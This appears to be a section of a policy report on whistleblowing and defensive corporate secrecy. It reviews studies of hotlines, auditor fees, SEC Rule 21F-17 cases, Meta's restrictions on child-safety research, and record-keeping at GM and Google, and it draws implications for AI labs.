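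At 20% of the companies, the researcher met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced messages or a link to the wrong web page. But about 90% of companies replied in time, so he concludes that critics exaggerate how often companies ignore reports.

The 2018 version describes some obstacles that would have given employees who tried to report good reason not to try again. At one company, the employee who answered the hotline told Soltes he had the wrong number, then later used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous address accepted messages only from identifiable company email accounts.

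Prompt replies were not always good ones. In the car park inquiry, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more information. About half approved the request and the rest forbade it. In the inquiry about the accounts, which described staff holding back invoices, the probability that the reply treated the matter as serious rose from about 4% to 18% if a named person had signed it.

Most of the obstacles look more like neglect than a strategy. They were more common at companies that Soltes's model predicted would have stronger financial controls, whereas we would expect the opposite if companies with something to hide were deliberately obstructing their own hotlines. Discouraging anonymity is more suspicious. In their codes of conduct, 13% of companies urged staff to identify themselves or warned that anonymous reports might be impossible to investigate. This was more common at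 companies with predicted weaknesses in their controls. It was also more common at companies with more regulatory violations, rising from about 10% of those with one recent violation to 17% of those with three. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate, so a company trying to improve might also ask for names, but it would still receive fewer reports if staff feared the consequences.

Soltes could observe a company's reply but not what it did next, so a company like ADT, a home-security firm, might well have passed his test. He quotes an ADT audit manager who wrote that the company's hotline received over 100 fraud allegations a year and that nobody had investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years could have led the company to a theft scheme if anyone had followed them up. The delay cost ADT more than $100,000, and the manager thought a proper investigation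 of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

### How auditors respond to an allegation

Outside auditors are among the few people who can see what a company does with its internal reports. Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021), in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, interviewed seven audit practitioners, including a partner who said their firm checked clients' hotline logbooks quarterly or twice a year. The auditors seldom investigated internal reports in depth, partly because they expected the company to have filtered what it showed them.

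Kuang and colleagues then examined 23,923 company-years from 2004 to 2014. In 770 of these, someone had made an allegation about financial matters to the US Department of Labor or under the False Claims Act. They compared these with the remaining company-years, weighted so that the two groups had a similar distribution of size, profitability and other characteristics. Auditors charged 9.3% more on average when there had been an allegation, and the details depended on whether the authorities or a court later upheld it:

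| | Allegation not upheld | Allegation upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years | 533 | 237 |
| Increase in the typical audit fee | About $156,000 | About $363,000 |
| Chance that the auditor finds the company's controls ineffective (normally 5.9%) | No significant change | 18.7% |

The higher fees may pay for more work, or may partly compensate auditors for the risk of being sued. Kuang and colleagues favour the first explanation, and found that a company was less likely to have to correct that year's accounts later if its auditor had put in more effort. *Whistleblowing allegations and auditor resignation* reports that auditors became less likely to resign after an allegation, preferring to stay and charge more. The extra fee after an unfounded allegation is modest, but such costs give even a compliant company some reason to tell fewer people what it is doing.

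Auditors already charged higher fees in the year before an allegation reached an outside authority, so they probably knew that something was wrong. Yet they were no more likely than usual to find the company's controls ineffective that year, even where the allegation later proved justified. They became more critical only after someone had gone outside the company, and an internal report had not had that effect.

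Some companies then repaired the fault. L-3 Communications, a defence contractor, faced an allegation that it had falsely charged the US Army for labour, and its auditor found its controls ineffective for 2014. The company disclosed, among other weaknesses, that staff had not properly reviewed employees' concerns about accounting or reported them to the appropriate senior managers and directors. In early 2016 it reported that it had fixed the weaknesses, and its auditor did not repeat the adverse opinion. More generally, companies that had faced an allegation were no more likely than others to receive an adverse opinion the following year. Auditors still charged these companies higher fees, so they had probably not stopped scrutinising them.

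Whistleblowers can also make other checks on a company less thorough. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* models an authority that relies on whistleblowers and so investigates less when nobody has made an allegation. The auditor then has less to fear from careless work, and under some conditions audits become worse overall. The danger is greatest where a company can keep its staff silent, because the authority would take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

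### Employees who report internally first

Most people who report to the SEC seem to have tried their own company first. Soltes, citing a 2018 SEC document, says 83% of those who contacted the SEC's whistleblower hotline had first reported internally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, also cites SEC data in its appeal *Call on AI Companies*, but its figure is three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards. Award recipients are an unusual group, since their information must have led to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, according to the law firm Outten & Golden, and most tips never earn an award.

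The SEC figures cover only people who went to the SEC, so they don't show how often internal channels fail. Suppose 1,000 employees report internally, managers satisfy 950 of them, and the other 50 go to the SEC along with ten people who never tried the internal channel. Then 83% of the 60 people at the SEC would have reported internally first, even though the internal channel satisfied 95% of those who used it. The SEC figures do suggest that companies often have a chance to fix a problem before a regulator hears of it. AIWI expects the same at AI labs, where researchers are used to arguing about problems with colleagues.

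Employees who report internally also reveal to their employer that they are unhappy. Kohn, Petit and colleagues examined 102 retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, with published decisions from 2010 to 2018, in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*. In 91% of the cases, the alleged retaliation was solely for an internal report. In 5% it was solely for a report to the government, and in 4% it was for both. Whistleblowers won a ruling on the merits in 19 cases, of which 18 involved only internal reports and one involved both kinds.

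Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal whistleblowers face higher rates of retaliation. Their data cannot establish this, because a rate requires the number of people who reported in each way and suffered no retaliation. The table shows what the 102 cases would imply if they were all the retaliation that occurred among 1,000 whistleblowers, under three invented assumptions about how many had reported only internally:

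| Share who reported only internally | Retaliation against them | Retaliation against everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| 91% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 98% | 9.5% | 45.0% |

The same 102 cases could therefore mean that internal reporting is much riskier, equally risky or much safer. The true share is unknown, but it could easily be very high because most people start with their employer. Kohn is also a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and he and his co-authors use the figures to argue for a bill that would extend Dodd-Frank's protection to internal reports.

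Reporting internally may still be risky, because an employer usually knows who complained to a manager, whereas the SEC lets people report confidentially. Court cases also leave out milder punishments, which may matter more in AI. One lab employee told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

The bill they support responds to *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who wants that protection therefore has a reason to go to the SEC before giving the company a chance to fix the problem, which weakens internal channels even at companies that want to use them.

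### Stock options and silence

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If an accountant has options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each and the price is now $30, the options would earn the accountant $100,000. If news of a fraud pushed the price down to $18, the options would earn nothing. The accountant therefore has a financial reason to keep the fraud quiet, even without threats from the company.

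*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looked for this incentive at 663 companies that shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Fortune (2017) reports that the companies issued 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting. Options for employees below senior management averaged 2.49% of all shares at these companies, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the sued companies, those that granted these employees more options during the alleged misreporting were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

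The pattern is what we would expect if managers were buying silence, but managers rarely record such a motive, and other explanations are possible. One is that fraud raises the share price, which may make it attractive to pay staff in shares instead of cash. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that when ordinary employees received more options, companies manipulated their earnings more, mainly through real business decisions rather than accounting entries. The relation was stronger where options gave employees a greater incentive to perform. Options may therefore lead employees to take part in the misconduct, as well as discourage them from reporting it. In his discussion of the study by Call and colleagues, Sloan describes their evidence as "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

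Most of the period that Call and colleagues studied also came before the SEC began its reward programme in 2011. Their study covers how companies may manage exposure in general, and does not show that companies granted more options in response to a new law. The New York tax study fits their account, since the state's whistleblower law had less effect at companies that granted more options.

AI labs pay their staff partly in equity for ordinary reasons, such as competing for researchers, so equity alone isn't evidence that they want to silence employees. It could still silence them, and it may also change where they report concerns. A researcher with valuable shares loses if a danger becomes public but gains if the lab quietly corrects it before release, which is a reason to prefer the internal channel. That helps safety only if managers act on the reports. If they ignore the researcher, going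 to an official still puts the shares at risk.

### Rule 21F-17 and confidentiality agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 with the reward programme, forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication breaks the rule.

The SEC first enforced its rule against impeding whistleblowers in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering and construction company. During internal investigations, KBR had made witnesses sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined, and even dismissed, if they discussed the matter without prior approval from its legal department. According to the SEC's order, the agency knew of no employee who had been kept from reporting by the statement, and of no case in which KBR had enforced it. KBR nevertheless paid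 $130,000, added wording that employees could report to government agencies without permission, and agreed to contact employees in the United States who had signed the old version.

The order established that the SEC could act on a clause's wording alone. This matters because an employee silenced by such a clause is unlikely to come forward and prove it.

The most recent reported order, of 22 May 2026, concerns the retailer Foot Locker. Its separation agreements between 2020 and 2024 waived the right to any award for communicating with the SEC or other agencies (Richman, 2026, *Foot Locker Fine Illustrates SEC's Whistleblower Priorities*). Removing the award can discourage a report almost as effectively as forbidding it. About 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, signed agreements with this waiver to receive severance pay. Without admitting the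 findings, Foot Locker paid $148,000 and accepted an order not to violate the rule again. According to Regulatory Oversight, this was the first such case under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, after many under his predecessor.

Foot Locker's penalty comes to about $1,000 for each agreement, which is unlikely to deter a large company that values its employees' silence. In 2023 the SEC imposed a much larger fine, $10 million, on the investment firm D. E. Shaw, partly for making departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with government agencies before they could receive deferred pay. Foot Locker was using its clause five years after the KBR order. The company may have held the rule in contempt, or it may not have noticed what the clause forbade, since lawyers also copy severance terms from old templates.

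The rule has two limits that matter for AI. It protects only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it would help an employee who reported that a lab had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who warned another agency about the danger itself. It also covers only obstacles such as contracts and threats, so an ordinary grant of options to all staff would be very hard to challenge under it. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements combined contracts and equity by putting equity at stake to enforce a promise of silence.

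### Working channels and paper ones

Companies' disclosures do not reliably show whether their reporting channels work. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that have reported a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a serious weakness since 2008. Wiedman and Zhu write on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that companies disclosed fewer weaknesses after the SEC programme began, including fewer in internal reporting programmes such as hotlines. But Soltes found obstacles at a fifth of the companies he studied several years later, and he notes that auditors do not normally check whether a hotline works when they assess a company's controls.

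Testing a channel requires following a report from start to finish. Employees must know the channel exists and be able to use it anonymously. Someone independent of the accused manager must then investigate, with the expertise to understand the complaint and the authority to stop the conduct. ADT's hotline failed at the investigation, and L-3's failed partly because the concerns did not reach the right senior managers and directors. The test should also cover what happened to the employee over the following year or two, including whether they still received interesting work.

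SB 53 covers part of the internal reporting process by requiring monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Anonymity will be harder to provide at an AI lab than at most of the companies in these studies, because only a handful of people could have reported a restricted test result.

Soltes recommends that investigators test a company's hotline themselves before giving the company credit for having one. A regulator could do the same at an AI lab, though it would need the lab's cooperation to reach a channel open only to certain employees. AIWI asks labs to publish the number of reports they receive and resolve, retaliation complaints, and how much staff know about and trust the system. Publishing only the number of reports would be risky because it would give executives who already want no reports another reason to keep the number low. A survey of whether staff know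 how to use the channel would make a low number much easier to interpret.

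## Cases of reduced record-keeping and restricted research

Employees can report only what they know, so a company can reduce its exposure by limiting what its staff study and write down in the first place. The closest known example at a technology company is Meta, which changed its rules for internal research within weeks of a whistleblower's disclosures in 2021.

The whistleblower, former product manager Frances Haugen, released a large collection of internal documents in autumn 2021, including studies that found Instagram harmful for some teenage girls. Four years later, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of deleting or doctoring research on harm to children. According to *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), a press release from Whistleblower Aid, the group representing them, they took their evidence to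 Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025 and later answered senators' questions in writing. Both had studied users of the virtual-reality (VR) headsets made by Meta's Reality Labs division.

Haugen's disclosures, rather than a new law, raised Meta's exposure. The case is therefore evidence of how a company may respond to exposure in general, but only indirect evidence of how it would respond to a whistleblower statute.

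### How Meta's rules changed

In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the company would keep studying the effects of its products. According to The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025), he spoke against other companies' tendency to avoid looking too closely "in case you find something that could be held against you". This is the problem Arlen identified, that monitoring creates evidence.

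Six weeks later, company lawyers gave Reality Labs researchers a slide presentation on "sensitive" topics, which included children, gender, race, elections and harassment. The slides described two ways to reduce the risk of studying these topics. Researchers could do highly sensitive work under legal privilege, which meant copying lawyers into every email about it, having them review all the findings, and sharing the findings only with people who needed to know. They could also choose their words carefully and leave it to lawyers to call something "illegal" or "not compliant".

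A Meta official was similarly careful about wording in a discussion in January 2022. An employee had analysed app reviews and concluded that children were driving other users away from Horizon Worlds, Meta's main VR app, which was then for adults only. The official replied that anyone sharing this more widely should avoid the word "kids" and could write "alleged minors with young sounding voices who may be underage".

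Outside pressure on Meta then grew. In March 2022 the FTC demanded information about its compliance with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of personal information from children under 13. By October 2022 Meta was also defending a large group of lawsuits in a California federal court over social media's effects on young people.

The Post also describes a memo that Meta's legal team sent to VR researchers in January 2023. It advised them that they might need to work under privilege if their results could pose "heightened regulatory, legal or media risk". Before running a survey, they were to consider whether any question was likely to bring up bad experiences or safety concerns. If so, they might have to reword it or refer the study to managers or lawyers. Meta gave some particularly sensitive research to outside contractors.

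TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* reports that Meta introduced wider rules for research on social issues the same year. In a letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Blackburn and nine other senators describe a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review before research on subjects including suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025).

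### What lawyers reviewed and refused

Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, so he saw its research before and after Haugen's disclosures. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, says that Meta locked down internal discussion groups, which made it nearly impossible for teams to share data, and that researchers working on safety or young users had to get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports. His later *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* adds that lawyers reviewed and edited almost every research report he published after the disclosures.

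Savage similarly says in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that a lawyer reviewed everything she wrote that she meant to share with anyone but her manager. According to Savage, lawyers also edited survey questions and interview guides, removed information from reports, and decided who could receive the reports.

Savage was the only VR researcher assigned to young users. She says lawyers kept her from investigating how many underage children used Meta's headsets, why, what harm they suffered and how the company could prevent it. Meta was then preparing to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10, but she says lawyers never let her do research with anyone under 13.

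One of her proposals, Project Horton, would have surveyed parents and teenagers in several countries about ways to establish a user's true age. The Post reports that Meta approved it with a $1 million budget. In December 2022 a lawyer said that senior leaders needed to review it again, and Meta cancelled it on the last day before the holidays. A manager gave the budget as the reason.

Sattizahn says lawyers removed questions from Meta's surveys after an earlier study produced uncomfortable answers. His first VR research found that 44% of users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Such harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says a lawyer then told him to drop all questions about emotions and psychological well-being from later surveys. When he objected, the lawyer agreed that the instruction was ridiculous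 but said they had to follow it.

The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany in April 2023. A mother told visiting Meta researchers that she did not let her sons interact with strangers in VR. Her teenage son then said adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn and a second researcher told the Post that their boss ordered them to delete the recording and all written records of the teenager's remarks. Meta's internal report on the research mentioned that German families feared grooming, but not that a child in the study had reportedly experienced it.

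Employees also limited what they told one another. Savage recalls a Facebook researcher who gave her a thorough document on the bullying of children, then asked her not to share it or reveal who had supplied it. Such a request has much the same effect as a formal access limit, but it would not appear on an access list.

The restrictions did not stop all inquiry. The researcher responsible for young VR users told the Post that, after a lawyer rejected her proposed study of harm, she worked with a product operations team that the research rules did not cover. They read public app reviews and Facebook groups, found hundreds of allegations of grooming, bullying and simulated sex, and compiled them in a 59-page document for a few colleagues. The document preserved some knowledge within the company, but unverified reviews are a poor substitute for a proper survey, and Meta later dismissed app reviews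 as an unreliable guide to users' ages.

### Meta's reply

Meta rejects the allegations. It told the Post that the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative. According to Scripps News, it called the claims at the hearing "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. Its answers to the particular points were:

- **Research on children.** It had no blanket ban on research about people under 13. It had produced research on young people's safety in VR, and had consulted children and parents when designing accounts for 10- to 12-year-olds.
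- **The new rules.** The changes after Haugen's disclosures were meant to make research accurate and of high quality, and to ensure that the company used the findings in its product decisions.
- **Lawyers.** They had long worked with researchers, and there was nothing controversial about advising them on privilege. Lawyers offered suggestions but never edited results, and research leaders decided which studies to pursue.
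- **Germany.** Meta neither confirmed nor denied that a manager had ordered the deletion. It said any deletion would have been to comply with COPPA and with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent.
- **Project Horton.** Research leaders dropped it because the company was already developing parental controls and a scheme that asked users to confirm their dates of birth.
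- **Overall effort.** As SiliconANGLE's *Meta whistleblowers claim company buried information on child safety* (2025) also reports, Meta had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on subjects including youth safety since the start of 2022. It had added protections over time, such as parental supervision and default settings that let teenagers communicate only with people they knew.

Savage and Sattizahn dispute nearly all of this. Savage says Meta approved Project Horton after releasing the parental controls in question, so the controls could not have made the project unnecessary. She also points out that Horton was an approved study that never happened, which makes a count of approved studies a poor measure of research. Sattizahn says that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of the 180 studies themselves, under the restrictions they complain about. Like a count of hotline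 reports, the figure doesn't show what was left out.

Both argue that the privacy laws did not apply to the German interview, because the researchers had not questioned the younger boy or recorded identifying details. Neither is a lawyer, and this may understate Meta's case, because the GDPR covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it, and the researchers had visited the boy's home. Their stronger point is that his mother had consented. Privacy law also does not explain why the internal report left out the allegation, since its authors could have included it without identifying anyone.

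### What the courts decided

Judges have considered related conduct in lawsuits over Meta's effects on teenagers, mainly when deciding whether the company could keep its lawyers' advice confidential. Legal privilege has a crime-fraud exception, under which clients cannot keep a lawyer's advice secret if they use it to further a crime, a fraud or certain other serious misconduct.

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams applied the exception to four internal messages and documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023. According to her ruling, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, researchers in two of them relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. A third concerned lawyers'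 efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits. The fourth recounted advice about a presentation to executives on harmful content that teenagers saw. According to the judge, the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, and Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine.

The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard of proof, and she said explicitly that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta told Bloomberg Law that the exchanges were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025).

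Later rulings went both ways:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2026 (reported) | District of Columbia | Judge refuses to reconsider the order |
| 14 January 2026 (reported) | Federal court in California | Judge finds that the exception does not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users |
| 18 May 2026 | Federal court in California | Messages in which lawyers urged an employee to alter a slide deck remain privileged, but Meta must produce the original deck |
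| 16 July 2026 | District of Columbia appeals court | Court declines to overturn the October order |

In her January refusal, Judge Williams accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it recharacterised the messages, according to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026). *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) and *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) report the Californian rulings. According to *Case Updates* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the appeals court found only that the order was not a "clear and indisputable error", so its decision is a limited victory for the District.

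In *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026), the Chamber had sided with Meta, arguing that the ruling threatened ordinary advice on minimising litigation risk. The concern is reasonable, since a company lawyer should ask whether a researcher's claim that the company broke a law is correct. But advice to correct a mistaken legal claim differs from advice to remove an accurate finding. The May ruling in California separates the two by protecting what the lawyers said while letting the states compare the original slides with the altered ones.

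A jury has also ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026). The verdict concerns Meta's public statements, not its research rules, and no court has yet decided whether those rules were a response to Haugen.

### What the documents show about motive

The table separates the allegations that Meta's own documents support from those that depend on witnesses:

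| Allegation | Evidence | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers told researchers to use privilege and limit sharing | Slides of November 2021; memo of January 2023 | This was ordinary advice |
| A lawyer discouraged collecting data on child users | A 2023 message citing "regulatory concerns" | The approved study did not cover children under 13 |
| Lawyers advised removing findings | Researchers' messages in the District of Columbia case | Nobody deleted or destroyed findings |
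| Lawyers could veto a study | Testimony, with partial support from one of those messages | Lawyers advise and research leaders decide |
| A manager ordered the deletion in Germany | Two researchers' accounts; the report's silence on the incident | Any deletion was to comply with privacy law |
| Meta wanted to be able to deny knowledge of harm | Inference from all of the above | The aim was accurate research |

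The first row has the strongest support. Meta's lawyers recommended putting research under privilege and restricting who saw it, both of which reduce exposure, and they gave legal and media risk as the reason. The last row matters most for defensive secrecy but has the weakest support, because confirming it requires knowing what Meta's lawyers and executives were thinking.

It is also unclear whom Meta feared. The slides came weeks after Haugen's disclosures and before the FTC's demand, which suggests that the leak prompted them. The most direct evidence is Savage's account that research managers and her assigned lawyer told her the changes would "protect" researchers if somebody leaked their work. But the documents from 2022 and 2023 mostly mention regulators and lawsuits. These threats are hard to separate, since a leak can start an investigation, which can lead to a lawsuit in which the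 other side demands more documents. A company might therefore fear a whistleblower mainly because of the investigations and lawsuits that could follow.

Sattizahn's comparison of research before and after 2021 also has a weakness, because he moved to Reality Labs in early 2022 and some of the difference he noticed may have been between divisions. He also says that Meta dismissed him in April 2024 after disputes about these restrictions. A dismissed employee may judge a former employer harshly, though Senator Grassley noted at the hearing that Sattizahn was rated as exceeding expectations in a March 2023 performance review (Rev, *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*). We need not rely on his word about the slides, the memo and the advice to remove findings, because documents support him.

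Meta's response went beyond secrecy. The Post reports that the company created parental controls for children aged 10 to 12 only after the FTC began investigating, so outside scrutiny seems to have produced at least one protection. But the example is ambiguous. Sattizahn cites an internal document describing a lower minimum age as an "alternative" way to answer the FTC's pressure over underage users, because children aged 10 to 12 would no longer count as underage. According to the senators' letter, only 2% of parents in one survey had turned on Instagram's parental controls.

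If Meta did intend to reduce its exposure, it failed, because the whistleblowers gave Congress thousands of pages, including the lawyers' slides and memo. A large company can hardly tell hundreds of researchers what not to write without putting the instructions in writing, and those instructions may look worse than the research would have. The restrictions also gave the researchers a new grievance. In terms of the earlier worked example, Meta reduced the number of people who knew about each finding but seems to have raised the chance that each of them would report it.

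### General Motors' discouraged words

At General Motors (GM), employees kept sparser records because they feared lawsuits. In 2014 the company recalled about 2.6 million cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Engineers had received reports of stalling about ten years earlier. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

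In his report, published that June, Valukas wrote that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. He did not trace the belief to a written policy or to an instruction from a particular lawyer. Defensive secrecy may therefore not appear in a company's rules, because staff may keep fewer records in response to a rumour about what lawyers want.

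The advice on wording, by contrast, was written down. A 2008 company presentation told employees to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". A longer list of words to avoid included "dangerous", "deathtrap" and "Kevorkianesque". Some of this advice was sensible, since exaggerating a minor fault misleads colleagues as well as juries. But Valukas also found that staff had kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers because it might attract the safety regulator's attention. A dealer searching for advice on a car that stalled could have missed the bulletin.

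Another gap in GM's records shows how much poor record-keeping can harm the company itself. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch but left its part number unchanged. GM's investigators later could not understand why newer cars had fewer failures, because the records showed the same switch. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a driver who had died discovered the difference by comparing the parts. The omission may not have been an attempt to avoid liability, but it hampered GM's engineers as much as any outsider.

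Valukas attributed the delay largely to employees who did not share information or take responsibility, so we cannot say how much of the delay the missing notes caused. His law firm had previously worked for GM, so his conclusions about senior management warrant some caution.

### Google's deleted chats

From 2008, Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees turned on chat history. American companies may generally delete records until they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, when they must start preserving relevant evidence. Google told employees involved in a case to keep relevant chats but let each of them decide which were relevant.

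Epic Games, a video-game company, sued Google in 2020 over its app store. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve chats and had "intended to subvert the discovery process", in which each side must hand over evidence. He ordered Google to pay the legal costs of the dispute over the chats, and later told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic that December.

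Two other judges criticised the practice but did not punish it. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search, declined to impose sanctions because the government had won without them. He warned that a company which leaves employees to decide what to preserve does so at its own peril. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema also imposed no sanctions in a case about online advertising, although she thought the deletions and Google's misuse of legal privilege might well deserve them. Google had trained employees to communicate carefully, and some had copied lawyers into messages that did not seem to seek legal advice.

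Google said it took its duties seriously and had handed over millions of documents. In 2023 it began automatically preserving the chats of employees involved in litigation, so the threat of sanctions seems to have improved its conduct. But the company had used its earlier system for about 15 years by then, and only one of the three judges penalised it. In terms of the deterrence condition, a company may have much to gain from deleting messages and only a modest chance of being penalised.

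The duty to preserve evidence would also do little to prevent defensive secrecy at an AI lab that faces no lawsuit. The lab could set its safety team's chats to disappear after a day. If an employee then reported a decision to an official, the lab would probably have to start preserving its messages, but the earlier ones would already be gone.

Neither GM nor Google was responding to a whistleblower law. Their conduct shows that large companies can operate for years while keeping fewer records, which was only an assumption in the economic models, but we cannot infer from it how often whistleblower protection leads companies to keep fewer records.

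### Freedom of information and written records

Government offers better evidence on how often openness changes behaviour, because researchers can study a whole institution and not just the organisations involved in scandals. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request official documents. Politicians often claim that these laws make officials write less down, which in Britain is called the "chilling effect". Tony Blair, whose government passed the UK's Freedom of Information Act, later called himself foolish for passing it.

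Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London, drawing partly on interviews with officials for a 2010 book on the Act's first years in central government, found little sign that the Act had caused officials to keep fewer or poorer records. Officials often said that having no record was more dangerous to them than having one released, since they might one day have to explain a decision. Where records had deteriorated, the researchers saw other likely causes, including time pressure, the growth of email and ministers' preference for informal meetings. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act in 2012 heard senior figures insist that it had harmed record-keeping, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

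This is mildly reassuring about AI labs, where researchers also need notes to do their jobs. But the evidence is limited, because an official who has stopped writing things down to avoid disclosure has little reason to admit it to an interviewer, and nobody can count documents that were never written. The Act also exempts policy advice, so officials could often be candid on paper without expecting the public to read it. Lab managers have no similar assurance that an employee who has seen their messages will not disclose them.

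### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

Economists have measured how discussion at the US Federal Reserve changed once speakers expected others to read their words, because records exist from before and after. The Fed's Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Its staff had long taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In 1993, amid pressure from Congress, members learned that the Fed had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

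Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) read transcripts from several years before and after this change and recorded who voiced disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew that the public would eventually read their words. This resembles the fear about whistleblower laws, except that the members withheld objections rather than documents.

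Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used software to sort by topic the statements committee members made while Alan Greenspan was chairman, from 1987 to 2006. They expected publication to affect newer members more than experienced ones, because newer members had more to prove, so they compared how the two groups changed after 1993, much as Berger and Lee compared two groups of companies.

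The economists found two effects. When members discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests that they had prepared better. When the committee discussed policy, newer members engaged less with their colleagues and kept closer to Greenspan's themes. The economists measured influence by checking whether others later spoke more about the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the gain from better preparation seems to have outweighed the loss from conformity.

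Both studies found that publicity discouraged open disagreement, but they differ on whether this made the discussion worse. Losing disagreement may matter more at a lab than it did at the Fed, because interest-rate decisions depend mostly on economic data that every committee member can see, while a safety decision may depend on one junior researcher mentioning a result that nobody else has examined.

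The comparison also has limits. Committee members knew that the transcripts would be published, but only after five years, whereas a lab's managers face a small chance of disclosure at any time. Committee members could not switch off the recording, but they could hold difficult conversations by telephone before the meeting. The transcripts would then show less disagreement only because members had moved it off the record. A lab's managers can keep such conversations off the record more easily, since no rule requires them to record their meetings.

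### Cases that nobody discovers

The company cases in particular suffer from a selection problem, because successful concealment goes unreported. These cases came to light through new whistleblowers at Meta, deaths and a lawsuit at GM, and litigation at Google, so they may involve clumsier methods or more serious harm than usual. Companies that leave their instructions unwritten are especially likely to be missing.

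Companies that responded well are also missing from the public record, since a manager who reads about a leak elsewhere and quietly fixes a similar fault does not make the news. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies face greater exposure, and that 700 improve their conduct and 300 conceal it, so the true share responding with secrecy is 30%. If outsiders learn of 5% of the concealments and 1% of the improvements, they will know of 15 concealments and seven improvements, and may think that about two-thirds of companies respond with secrecy. If they instead learn of 1% of the concealments and 2% of the improvements, they will know of three and 14, and may put the share at less than a fifth.

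Collecting more scandals would only add cases that came to light in the same way as the existing ones, so researchers would need to choose companies before knowing how they had behaved. They would then need to compare the companies' rules on chat deletion, legal review and access to research before and after a leak at a competitor. They could also ask staff at every company whether managers had discouraged them from taking notes or running a study. Employees at the most secretive companies might not answer candidly, but the researchers would at least know which companies had declined to take part.

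## AI labs: limits on access, leak investigations and dismissals

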